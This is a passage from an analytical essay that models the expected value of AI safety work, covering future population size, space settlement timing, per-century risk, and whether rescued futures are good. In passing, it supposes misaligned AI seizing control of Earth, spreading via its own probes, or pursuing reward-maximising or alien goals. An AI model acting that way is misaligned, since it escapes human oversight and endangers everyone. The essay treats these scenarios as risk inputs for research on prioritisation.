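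But a digital population might not reach its maximum. If people create digital minds only as companions, a few for each human may be enough. Even in a fully automated economy, specialised tools without goals or personalities might do most of the work. Caviola and Saad's participants also suggested that people might refuse to create a population whose interests outweighed their own. Such limits could fail if digital minds were free to copy themselves, or if some people thought it good to create as many happy minds as possible. One participant doubted that the world could coordinate well enough to prevent this.

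Defenders of large estimates reply that a small chance of an enormous population is enough to make the expected population large. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper points out that even a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting another billion years on Earth, at ten billion lives a century, gives an expected number of future lives of at least 10¹⁴. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a one in 10¹⁶ chance of 10⁵⁶ future people still gives an expected number of 10⁴⁰, so disputing the size of the future is not a promising way to reject strong longtermism.

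The 0.1% version is a good reply to Thorstad, because demographers can't be 99.9% sure of birth rates thousands of years from now. The version that relies on a one in 10¹⁶ chance of a vast happy population is much less convincing, because the same chance of an equally vast but miserable population would cancel it, and nobody can estimate either probability well enough to say which is larger.

Less extreme assumptions still give a very large number. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure for what safety spending achieves, AI safety is as cost-effective as malaria nets if success leads to about 25 billion future lives. The discounts would have to reduce Newberry's estimate of 10³⁰ by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁹ to reach that number. The four invented discounts reduce it by a factor of a billion, without changing the assumption that civilisation settles the Solar System and survives there for 2.5 billion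 years.

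## When space settlement begins and whether civilisation lasts that long

Explosive growth driven by advanced AI could bring large-scale settlement of the Solar System forward by more than a thousand years, and aligned AI might help civilisation survive longer by protecting it from other dangers. But an enormous future population adds little to the value of reducing AI risk if civilisation will probably die out before that population exists.

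### How AI could bring settlement forward

People use about 20 trillion watts today. Running digital minds on 1% of the Sun's output, as Newberry imagines, would use about 200 billion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach that level in about 1,300 years. It would take 99 years at 30% a year and 38 years at 100% a year, which is the growth rate Forethought estimates for robot factories.

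Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the best-known physical case for early space settlement in a 2013 paper, *Eternity in six hours*. They imagine machines that take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the job takes only decades. The collectors then power the launch of self-copying probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg think humanity could probably do this in the foreseeable future if automation improves enough, and advanced AI could supply that automation.

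A richer economy can launch probes earlier, but it can't make them travel faster than light. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star and a million years to cross the Milky Way. If settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of the time since they left. Growth of 2% a year takes 1,290 years longer than growth of 30% a year to raise output a trillionfold. Suppose settlers who start on time expand for a million years, and the value they produce each year is proportional to the volume they occupy. Starting 1,290 years late would then reduce the total value by only about 0.5%.

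None of this shows that anyone would settle space. Rethink Priorities points out that AI could be good enough to protect us from existential risks but not to solve the problems of space travel. People might also disagree about whether to settle space, and AI that follows the wishes of a broad coalition might not do it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds that a population would have to be aggressively focused on expansion to keep spreading in every direction for many centuries.

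Political opposition could stop space settlement, but a ban would have to bind everybody for as long as civilisation survived, because one group with self-copying probes would be enough to start settling space.

### What growth is worth if civilisation might not last

Thorstad modifies the Simple Model by letting value grow. With linear growth, the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one. With quadratic growth it is worth N² times as much, and with cubic growth N³ times, roughly what steady expansion through space would produce. Every century still carries the same risk, r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

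Linear growth: f·v/r

Quadratic growth: f·v·(2 − r)/r²

Cubic growth: f·v·(r² − 6r + 6)/r³

Thorstad works out the value of a 10% cut:

| Risk per century | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v | 7.5 × 10⁷v |
| 0.02% | 500v | 5 × 10⁶v | 7.5 × 10¹⁰v |

Growth adds little when risk is high because civilisation is unlikely to survive to the valuable centuries. Its chance of lasting 2,000 years is about 1% at 20% risk per century and 96% at 0.2%. The contrast is even greater per percentage point of risk removed, because a 10% cut removes two points when the risk is 20% but only 0.02 points when it is 0.2%. With cubic growth, each point is worth about 30v at 20% risk and 3.7 billion v at 0.2%.

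In these models, growth starts immediately and does not depend on AI. It is also slow compared with an AI boom. Even with cubic growth, the value of a century takes about 900 years to rise a thousandfold, whereas an economy growing by 30% a year would take 26 years.

Exponential growth for ever would be far too fast. Thorstad calculates that if output per person kept growing by 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Growth at that rate would also make the expected value of the future infinite even at 20% risk per century, because the value of each century needs to grow by only a quarter per century, or about 0.2% a year, to offset that risk.

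Muñoz Morán, in *Technical Report*, avoids this problem with a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a cap. The value of year t is

c / (1 + ((c − s)/s)·e^(−gt))

where c is the cap, s is the starting value and g is the initial growth rate. Value reaches half the cap after ln((c − s)/s)/g years. For a cap a trillion times the starting value, that is 92 years if g is 30% and about 1,380 years if g is 2%. Because the model runs in years, it can show a boom that begins and ends within a single century.

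The AI transition can also be represented more simply, as one sudden jump. Suppose that every century after success is worth G·v and carries a later risk of r. Then

Vs = G·v·(1 − r)/r

Newberry's Solar System would hold 10²³ digital minds at a time, compared with the ten billion lives in v, so G is 10¹³. If settlement on this scale is delayed by D centuries, civilisation has to survive that long first, which multiplies Vs by (1 − r)^D. Whatever value the future has in the meantime comes on top, but without growth it is at most (1 − r)/r times v. The table includes it:

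| When the jump happens | 20% later risk | 1% later risk | 0.1% later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 × 10¹³v | 10¹⁵v | 10¹⁶v |
| After 1,000 years | 4 × 10¹²v | 9 × 10¹⁴v | 10¹⁶v |
| After 10,000 years | 8,000v | 4 × 10¹⁴v | 9 × 10¹⁵v |
| After 100,000 years | 4v | 4 × 10¹⁰v | 4 × 10¹⁵v |

If the jump happens immediately, success is worth 40 trillion v even with a 20% risk of catastrophe in every later century. Thorstad's result that high risk keeps the stakes modest therefore depends on value growing slowly. At the same risk, a delay of 10,000 years cuts the value of success about five billionfold, but at 0.1% risk per century it reduces that value by less than a tenth.

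On the total view, assumptions about AI and growth matter most through their effect on when space settlement begins. The enormous future population that Newberry estimates adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk if risk stays high for ever and settlement is in the distant future. With the same population and level of risk, that population adds far more value if settlement begins in the next century.

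### Speed or safety

The value of fast growth may not justify hurrying towards advanced AI. Bostrom considered a similar question about settling space in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, and concluded that people who want to maximise total welfare should put safety ahead of speed. Every year of delay means giving up an enormous number of possible lives, but an existential catastrophe would take away all the years in which civilisation could have used the stars, rather than a few of them. If civilisation would otherwise last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about ten million years of delay.

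The answer changes if something else might destroy civilisation while it waits. Suppose a delay would raise the survival probability, p, from 90% to 91%, and that nearly all the value of the future comes after the AI transition. The longest delay worth accepting is the D that solves

(1 − r)^D = 0.90/0.91

where r is now the risk per century from causes other than AI during the delay. The table compares this with the chance of surviving the 1,290 years that explosive growth would save:

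| Risk per century while waiting | Chance of surviving 1,290 years | Longest delay worth accepting for one point of p |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 5 years |
| 5% | 52% | 22 years |
| 1% | 88% | 110 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,100 years |
| 0.0001% | 99.999% | 1.1 million years |

At 0.1% risk, growing slowly would reduce the chance of reaching the ceiling by about 1%, so speed matters very little compared with safety. At 20% risk, fast growth makes civilisation about 18 times as likely to reach the ceiling, and even a ten-year pause has to raise p by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

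Bostrom's conclusion is therefore strongest for people who think the world would be fairly safe without advanced AI. Someone who expects engineered pandemics or nuclear war to destroy civilisation soon has a reason to hurry AI development, at least if success would reduce those dangers.

### Whether aligned AI would end the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis gives a large value to survival even if risk is high today. Thorstad models it with a risk of r in each of the next N centuries and a much lower risk, rₗ, in every century after that. A safe world is worth

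V_safe = v·(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

and the world today is worth

V = v·[1 − (1 − r)^N]·(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N·V_safe

The first part of the sum is the value of the dangerous centuries. The rest is the value of a safe world multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe

If the present risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth:

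| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

One passage in the paper gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16v. High values require both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. For example, somebody with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend should try hard to survive it. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, almost nothing they did today would help.

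If the AI transition ends the danger within this century, N is 1 and the values are 2v, 20v and 200v for the three levels of later risk. Multiplying V_safe by G also accounts for the growth that AI brings. A thousandfold increase, for example, raises 20v to about 20,000v.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting against common threats. He replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them. The hypothesis requires risk to fall by a much larger factor.

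However, in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the question is too difficult to address in one paper. His case against the hypothesis therefore leaves out the possibility that matters most for estimating the value of AI safety.

Living on several planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad thinks a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a misaligned superintelligence that controlled the Earth. Settlements around different stars might have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but he doesn't expect such settlements for many millennia.

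Explosive growth weakens the point about timing, since the first interstellar probes could leave within a century or two. The protection that settlements would bring depends on whether they fail independently. If ten star systems each had a separate 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But war between settlements, or a misaligned AI system with its own probes, could threaten them all. If such dangers had a 1% chance per century of destroying every settlement, adding more settlements couldn't reduce the risk of losing them all below 1% per century.

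### What AI would have to do

Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises behind the view that aligned AI will end the time of perils and that preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. Five of them concern later risk:

- aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks;
- it prevents catastrophes from any misaligned AI that people build later;
- it stays aligned indefinitely;
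- nobody with bad intentions ever controls it;
- no danger that we haven't thought of destroys civilisation.

All five are uncertain. AI might predict a supervolcano without being able to stop it, and war between great powers could be even harder to prevent. Biological weapons might become so much easier to make than to defend against that the only protection is constant surveillance, which people might refuse. Developers might also make aligned AI less capable to keep it safe, leaving it too weak to manage other risks.

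Carl Shulman, whom Rethink Priorities quotes for an opposing view, thinks that if civilisation survives, the extinction rate will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. He thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach such a robust state.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that they all held would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Rethink Priorities presents these figures only as an illustration and warns that multiplying many stages can be misleading. The premises are correlated, and some may not be necessary. An estimate of Vs doesn't need the premises about how dangerous AI is now, because it assumes that the transition succeeds. On the same assumptions, the chance that all five premises about later risk held would be 3% at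 50% each, or 24% at 75% each.

Even a 3% chance is enough to raise Vs a great deal. Suppose later risk falls to 0.01% per century if the five premises hold and stays at 20% otherwise. Without any growth, Vs is

0.03 × 9,999v + 0.97 × 4v = 304v

Putting the average risk, 19.4%, into the Simple Model gives only about 4v. The right method is to calculate the value of the future at each level of risk and then average those values, because nearly all the expected value comes from futures where risk is low. With a 50% chance of lasting safety, Vs would be about 5,000v.

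The same reasoning applies to very long lifespans. Even a constant risk of 0.01% per century gives an expected lifespan of only about a million years. To match Newberry's 2.5 billion years, the risk would have to be about one in 25 million per century. Nobody can show that aligned AI would make civilisation that safe, but an estimator can still give the possibility some weight. A 1% probability would contribute 250,000v before accounting for any growth.

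### How long a safety measure has to last

The benefits of safety work also depend on how long its effects last, which Muñoz Morán calls persistence. A law limiting the computing power available for AI might last only five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Ord's original model fixes the duration at one century.

In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the risk is 0.2229% a year for 100 years, which adds up to 20% over the century. It then falls to 0.01% a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. A measure that halves the risk for its first five years is worth about 29 years like the present one. Repeating the calculation for other durations gives:

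| How long the measure halves the risk | Gain, in years like the present one |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 |
| 5 years | 29 |
| 50 years | 290 |
| 100 years | 600 |
| 500 years | 710 |

Until the dangerous century ends, each year of protection adds about six years of value. After that, each extra year adds only about a quarter of a year, because little risk remains. If AI causes most of the risk and the transition takes twenty years, safety measures that last throughout the transition would provide most of the available benefit. A rule that lapsed after five years could leave most of the risk in place, so an estimate of Δp should cover the whole transition.

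### Whether growth makes civilisation safer

Later risk might also fall simply because people get richer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models an economy that divides its workers and researchers between consumption, C, and safety, H. The annual risk of an existential catastrophe is proportional to

C^m / H^n

In Aschenbrenner's main simulation, m is 0.4 and n is 0.3, so doubling both consumption and safety makes the world about 7% more dangerous. But richer people care more about safety, as in Jones's models. If γ (how quickly extra consumption loses its value) is above 1, society keeps moving people into safety work, and risk rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

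Aschenbrenner sets today's risk at about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, humanity then has a 19.3% chance of surviving in the long run, given that it has survived until now. If population growth doubles from 1% to 2% for thirty years, the economy becomes permanently larger and the chance rises to 20.8%. Risk is higher at first, possibly for hundreds of years, but people become rich enough to demand safety sooner. If faster population growth for forty years is instead followed by none for the next forty, the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points, because the temporary boom adds danger without leaving people any richer in the end.

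Aschenbrenner doesn't intend these numbers as a forecast. The decline in risk takes hundreds or even thousands of years. If m is much larger than n and research gets harder quickly, safety technology can't keep up with the growing danger, and catastrophe is inevitable however much is spent on safety. On low estimates of the returns to research, an m of 0.5 and an n just below a third would be enough for this to happen.

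Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis but thinks it is wrong to treat consumption as the source of danger. Consumption drives climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but each country has an incentive to leave safety to others.

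Rivalry is a more serious problem for AI. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The same fear could lead even rich governments to deploy AI they don't trust, so safety after the transition probably depends at least as much on agreements between powerful actors as on how much people can afford to spend.

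### Whether faster change brings new dangers sooner

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with a given level of technology, as we now live with nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing new technology, for example by running an experiment that could go badly wrong.

With state risk, faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) the risk per unit of time at that level, the total risk between now and the distant future is

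X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Suppose X is 1, so that the chance of survival is 37%. If technology advances twice as fast at every level, X falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to 61%. Stopping is fatal unless the present level is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare it to reliving the past century again and again, with its nuclear standoffs, until one of them ends in catastrophe.

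Faster growth may not reduce transition risk. If society will eventually carry out a particular set of dangerous experiments, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never doing them would be safer. Speed could also make each experiment more dangerous. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation. This could happen in an AI boom if laboratories run so many projects at once that nobody has time to learn from accidents.

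These results also assume that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where they don't. The risk at time t is (1 + t)^k/(1 + t)², where the numerator represents dangerous technology and the denominator represents protection, which improves at its own pace. The total risk over all time is finite only if k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k rises to 1.5, so that dangerous technology advances faster but protection doesn't, catastrophe becomes certain.

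In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that total risk is usually lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate could easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one for racing through the AI transition, because AI could speed up the design of weapons or new AI systems much more than it speeds up the development of laws and institutions to control them.

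If later risk comes from new technologies rather than the passage of time, saving 1,290 years through explosive growth does not make civilisation safer. If each century's worth of progress at 2% growth carries a 1% risk, then 30% growth fits nearly fourteen centuries' worth of that progress into 105 years, with a total risk of about 13%. A careful estimate should place that 13% in roughly the first century after success.

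Even so, a dangerous boom may reduce the value of success much less than a small permanent risk does. With G at 10¹³ and a later risk of 0.01% per century, success is worth about 10¹⁷v. A one-time extra risk of 13% at the start would lower that to about 9 × 10¹⁶v. Raising the later risk to 1% per century would instead lower it to 10¹⁵v, a loss of 99%.

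## How good the futures rescued by safety work are likely to be

AI safety work makes a difference only in worlds where the AI transition would otherwise have failed. If those worlds tend to be badly governed, the futures that safety work rescues will be worse than the average successful future, even if the work has no harmful side effects. Similarly, seat belts save lives only in crashes, so the drivers they save are probably more reckless than average, even though the belts didn't make them reckless.

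The usual calculation multiplies Δp, the rise in survival probability, by Vs, the average value of all successful futures. It should instead use Vr, the average value of the rescued futures. If failure is worth nothing and rescued futures are a tenth as good as the average successful one, a project worth 1v under the usual calculation is worth only 0.1v.

### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell approximate the value of the future as

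value = S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without anything that makes the long-run future nearly worthless. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The model sets the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, so someone using it should expect only a one-in-10,000 chance of anything better. If AI is the only danger, S corresponds to p and F to Vs. The model also assumes that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving later centuries.

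MacAskill and Trammell suggest 80% for S and 10% for F, which makes the future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to that value, while raising F by one point adds 0.8 points, or eight times as much. They prefer to compare equal proportional reductions in each shortfall from 100%. By that measure, removing 1% of the 90-point shortfall in F is worth 36 times as much as removing 1% of the 20-point shortfall in S.

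One guess is that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel out. All these comparisons assume that a rescued future is as good as any other surviving one.

### A well-run world and a badly run one

MacAskill and Trammell doubt that assumption. They imagine two equally likely states of the world:

| State of the world | Risk of existential catastrophe | Flourishing |
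|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

The average risk is 20% and the average flourishing is 10%. Out of 100 such worlds, one well-run world and 19 badly run ones would fail without help. A world rescued by safety work therefore has a 95% chance of being badly run. Flourishing is 1% in badly run worlds and 19% in well-run ones, so the expected flourishing of a rescued future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Because this is well below the 10% average, Forethought concludes that raising survival by one percentage point would be about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

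The 1.9% is correct, but it should be compared with the average flourishing of worlds that survive without help, not with 10%, because F is the value of the future given survival. Well-run worlds survive more often, which raises that average. Of the same 100 worlds, 49 well-run and 31 badly run ones survive without help, and their average flourishing is about 12%. Rescued futures are therefore about a sixth as good as the average surviving one.

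The result also depends on where the safety work succeeds. The value of a rescued future is

Vr = Σ qᵢ·Δpᵢ·Vᵢ / Σ qᵢ·Δpᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability of each state, Δpᵢ is how much the work raises the chance of survival in that state, and Vᵢ is how good the future is there if it survives. With MacAskill and Trammell's two states, Vr could be anywhere from 1% to 19%:

| What the work does | Points of risk removed, well run | Points of risk removed, badly run | Flourishing of rescued futures |
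|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk in both states | 1 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Halves the risk, but only one in ten badly run worlds adopts it | 1 | 1.9 | 7.2% |
| Removes the same number of points in both | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Works only in well-run worlds | 1 | 0 | 19% |
| Works only in badly run worlds | 0 | 1 | 1% |

MacAskill and Trammell's 1.9% figure holds only if the risk falls by the same fraction in well-run and badly run worlds. That assumption seems too pessimistic for a safety technique that slows developers down, because companies in a badly run world would be less likely to use it. It is more plausible for a measure that restrains reckless companies, since most of them would be in badly run worlds. The risk could fall by the same number of percentage points in both worlds only if the reduction were small, because the well-run world has just two points of risk to remove.

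This effect is easy to miss in the three-term formula. Halving the risk in both states raises survival from 80% to 90% but adds only 0.19 points of value. Most of the additional surviving worlds are badly run, so the average flourishing of surviving worlds falls from 12% to 10.9%, making ΔVs negative. An estimator who sets ΔVs to zero because the work has no side effects would multiply the ten-point rise in survival by the original 12%, get a gain of 1.2 points, and overestimate the benefit sixfold.

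In this example, the correction reduces the value of a rescue by at most a factor of about twelve, as long as badly run futures are not worse than nothing. This is because one rescue in twenty would still save a well-run world, even if badly run futures were worthless. A factor of twelve is small compared with the disagreement about growth and population, which changes Vs by factors of billions.

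The correction can still turn a gain into a loss. If badly run futures had a flourishing of −2%, rescued futures would average about −1%, even though surviving futures overall would average almost 11%. In *Supplement*, a repost of the same essay, MacAskill (2026) notes that worlds at high risk of catastrophe may also be at high risk of threats and astronomical suffering. Someone could therefore expect the future to be good on average but think preventing a catastrophe would do harm.

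Worlds that need rescuing may also be more likely to destroy themselves later. Suppose that well-run worlds face a later risk of 0.1% per century and badly run ones 20%. On the Simple Model, their futures are worth 999v and 4v respectively. The average successful future is worth about 613v, but the average rescued one is worth only 54v. Allowing for growth by multiplying the value of every later century by the same amount would not change the ratio between these two averages.

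### When more dangerous worlds are also more valuable

The correlation could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell point out that nobody knows how much capability an ideal algorithm could get out of a given amount of computation. If it could get a lot, AI could become dangerous faster, which raises the risk of a takeover. But each unit of computation could also produce more value, for instance by supporting more digital minds. Preventing a takeover would then be evidence that the future is worth more than expected.

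For example, suppose algorithms are equally likely to end up very efficient or fairly inefficient. The risk is 30% in the efficient case and 10% in the inefficient case, but a successful future is worth ten times as much in the efficient case. If safety work halves the risk in both cases, three-quarters of the futures it rescues are in the efficient case, and the average rescued future is worth about 1.6 times as much as the average successful one.

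MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, because it is unclear how closely efficiency is linked to either risk or value. They acknowledge that this is debatable. Both arguments could be true, since poor government might make a dangerous world worse while efficient algorithms let it support more welfare.

A simple rule gives the size of the correction if nearly all the expected value lies in one kind of world and safety work cuts risk by the same fraction everywhere:

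Vr / Vs = odds of failure in the valuable worlds / odds of failure overall

The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. If the overall risk is 20% and the risk in the valuable worlds is 30%, the odds of failure in the valuable worlds are about 1.7 times the overall odds. If the risk in the valuable worlds is only 2%, their odds are about a twelfth of the overall odds.

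An estimator who expects explosive growth and vast digital populations should ask whether the worlds that could produce them are unusually dangerous. The usual calculation probably understates the value of safety work if growth comes from AI systems that improve faster than people can test them, and probably overstates it if only careful, well-governed societies would turn growth into good lives.

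How good a rescued future is likely to be also depends on what threatened it. In 2018, Trammell asked readers to imagine that people are either peaceful by nature or permanently prone to violence, and that the future will be good in the first case and terrible in the second. Asteroids are as likely to hit peaceful worlds as violent ones, so deflecting an asteroid saves an average world, whereas preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent ones. By the same reasoning, fixing a technical flaw that careful developers could easily have missed should rescue better worlds, on average, than stopping a reckless race between companies or countries.

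Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* recommends that people working on one of several factors that multiply together act as if they were optimistic about the others. In the two-state example, removing a point of risk from the well-run world is worth 19 times as much as removing one from the badly run world. Safety researchers should therefore give extra weight to projects that would work in a world that is otherwise going well. The same article estimates that uncertainty about flourishing makes work to improve it look about half as promising, because the quality of the future may be largely settled whatever we do.

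### Whether preventing extinction only buys a little time

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more radical objection. He starts with a calculation in which each dollar reduces the risk of near-term human extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and the future contains an expected 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. Multiplying the two gives about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar.

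This calculation assumes that when extinction becomes less likely, every other future becomes more likely in the same proportion, including the few futures that contain nearly all the expected lives. Grilo thinks most of the probability would move to worlds only slightly better than the ones where humanity dies out soon, such as a world where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He expects the increase in probability to shrink rapidly as worlds become more valuable, and to be negligible for astronomically valuable ones.

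Grilo doubts that preventing extinction soon would affect the distant future. He compares the question to finding a pen missing from his desk after ten minutes away. The pen could in principle have travelled 180 million kilometres at the speed of light, but it is probably still in his home. He also argues that when people can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as with global health programmes, those effects fade within decades or centuries, which he considers a strong reason for doubt. Defining existential risk reduction as permanently improving the future doesn't answer the objection, because someone still has to show that a particular project does this.

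Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, replied with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, where the only way off is a dangerous week-long journey by raft. Someone who survives the journey usually goes on to live for decades. If humanity similarly faces a short period of danger followed by either ruin or a near-best future, preventing extinction mainly makes the near-best future more likely.

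Moorhouse accepted that this picture can be misleading, because preventing extinction might mostly lead to poor futures, or make very bad futures more likely as well as very good ones. He was unsure how much weight to give general assumptions that effects fade, compared with evidence about humanity's actual situation.

Grilo's argument is a good reason not to assume that every rescued world has a vast future, but it would make safety work unimportant on the total view only if the chance of such a future were extremely small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, malaria nets would do more good than AI safety spending only if a rescued world had less than a one in 4 × 10¹⁹ chance of a future as large as Newberry's Solar System estimate. The fading effects of health programmes can't justify such a low probability, since those programmes don't determine whether a civilisation exists at all.

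Evidence about later risk would help settle the disagreement. If civilisation faces a 20% risk in every century, a world that survives the AI transition will probably die out within a few centuries. This is close to Grilo's view, in which preventing one catastrophe gives civilisation a little time before the next. If the risk is 0.1% per century, Moorhouse's comparison to a raft fits better.

Vr also depends on how long the safety work's effects last. A security team that stops one misaligned AI system may gain only a few months if a competitor is about to build another, while an alignment method that still works on more capable systems could end the danger for good. An estimator should give the two projects very different values of Vr, even if they prevent the same number of catastrophes this decade.

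Moorhouse's picture would also be more convincing if surviving futures were nearly all close to the best possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls a strong version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, and that nothing we do can lead to anything in between. The paper considers three arguments for it:

- any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it was near the best;
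- there might be a limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations would approach;
- the best way of using resources might be so much better than the others that any future without it is worth almost nothing.

Forethought finds none of these arguments convincing. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing moral arguments. A limit on how good things can get doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can get. The evidence about the best uses of resources is mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly, which would put the total value somewhere in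 the middle.

In comments on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, one reader defended a weaker version, in which most permanent changes away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible and so are practically existential catastrophes. Another reader argued that if a vast number of groups divided up space, the good and bad ones would average out. Most surviving futures would then have a similar total value, so survival would be the main thing left to influence.

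However, the failure of Dichotomy is not enough to support Grilo's conclusion, which requires the values of rescued futures to be clustered very close to zero. If they were spread evenly between zero and the best possible value, rescued futures would on average be worth half as much as the best.

### Surviving when extinction is likely

To somebody who thinks AI is 99% likely to kill everyone, survival would suggest that something unusual had happened. Terrorists might have destroyed the data centres, a small group might have used AI to seize power, or civilisation might have collapsed before anyone built superintelligence. Governments might also have shown much better judgement than expected.

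These worlds differ so much that it is hard to know how to improve them in advance. For example, giving governments more power over AI companies could help in worlds where humanity survives because governments are unusually sensible, but could do harm in worlds where it survives only because foolish governments start a nuclear war that stops AI development. A collapse or a coup could also wipe out any earlier policies.

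Survival doesn't always require a dramatic event. If it depended entirely on the random numbers developers use to start training one AI system, a lucky draw could save an otherwise ordinary world.

This argument is much stronger for worlds that survive without help than for worlds that safety work rescues. If researchers find a reliable way to align AI, that discovery explains why the world survived, so we don't need to suppose that a war or coup happened as well. Rescued futures might therefore be better than those that survive without help.

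Suppose only 1% of worlds survive by default. In four-fifths of those, a disaster has stopped AI development and the future is worth 99v. In the rest, developers got lucky and the future is worth 100,000v. The average survivor is then worth about 20,000v, but a world rescued by a technical solution is worth 100,000v, about five times as much. A pessimist who multiplied Δp by the value of the average survivor would therefore underestimate the value of technical safety work. This advantage would disappear if the work succeeded by permanently stopping AI development, because the rescued world would then not have the growth either.

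### Near misses in alignment

Partial success is a bigger worry, because an AI system might care enough about people to keep them alive while ignoring something else they need for a good life. One participant in an online discussion of such near misses described full alignment as a tiny target surrounded by them. If human values have many parts and missing one or two is enough to make life bad, large numbers of people could survive but have terrible lives.

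Another participant thought that most failures would leave nobody alive, because an AI system that maximises its reward signal, or that has developed an alien goal during training, has no particular reason to keep people alive. Survival would then be strong evidence that alignment had worked. The first participant replied that full alignment was so unlikely that, in most futures where people survive, alignment could still have narrowly failed.

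The disagreement depends on two probabilities. Let a be the chance that developers fully align AI, and let m be the chance that people survive if they don't. The chance that a surviving world is misaligned is

(1 − a)·m / (a + (1 − a)·m)

If m is 5% and a is 50%, only about 5% of surviving worlds are misaligned. If a is instead 1%, about 83% are. Nobody has reliable estimates of either number, so these examples give no firm reason to expect near misses to be common. But they show why someone who is very pessimistic about alignment should worry about how good survival would be, as well as how likely it is.

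The value of safety work depends on how good the worlds it moves from extinction to survival are. Techniques that make AI slightly better aligned might mostly turn extinctions into near misses, even if most worlds that survive without help are fully aligned. Suppose a project prevents extinction in one world out of a hundred. If all the rescued worlds become full successes worth 100v, the project is worth 1v. If 60% become near misses worth −50v and the rest become full successes, it is worth only 0.1v.

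Some near misses would be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes. A project that turns extinctions into these near misses makes human survival more likely without raising p. Its value depends on whether those futures are better or worse than extinction.

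## How safety work could change the quality of surviving futures

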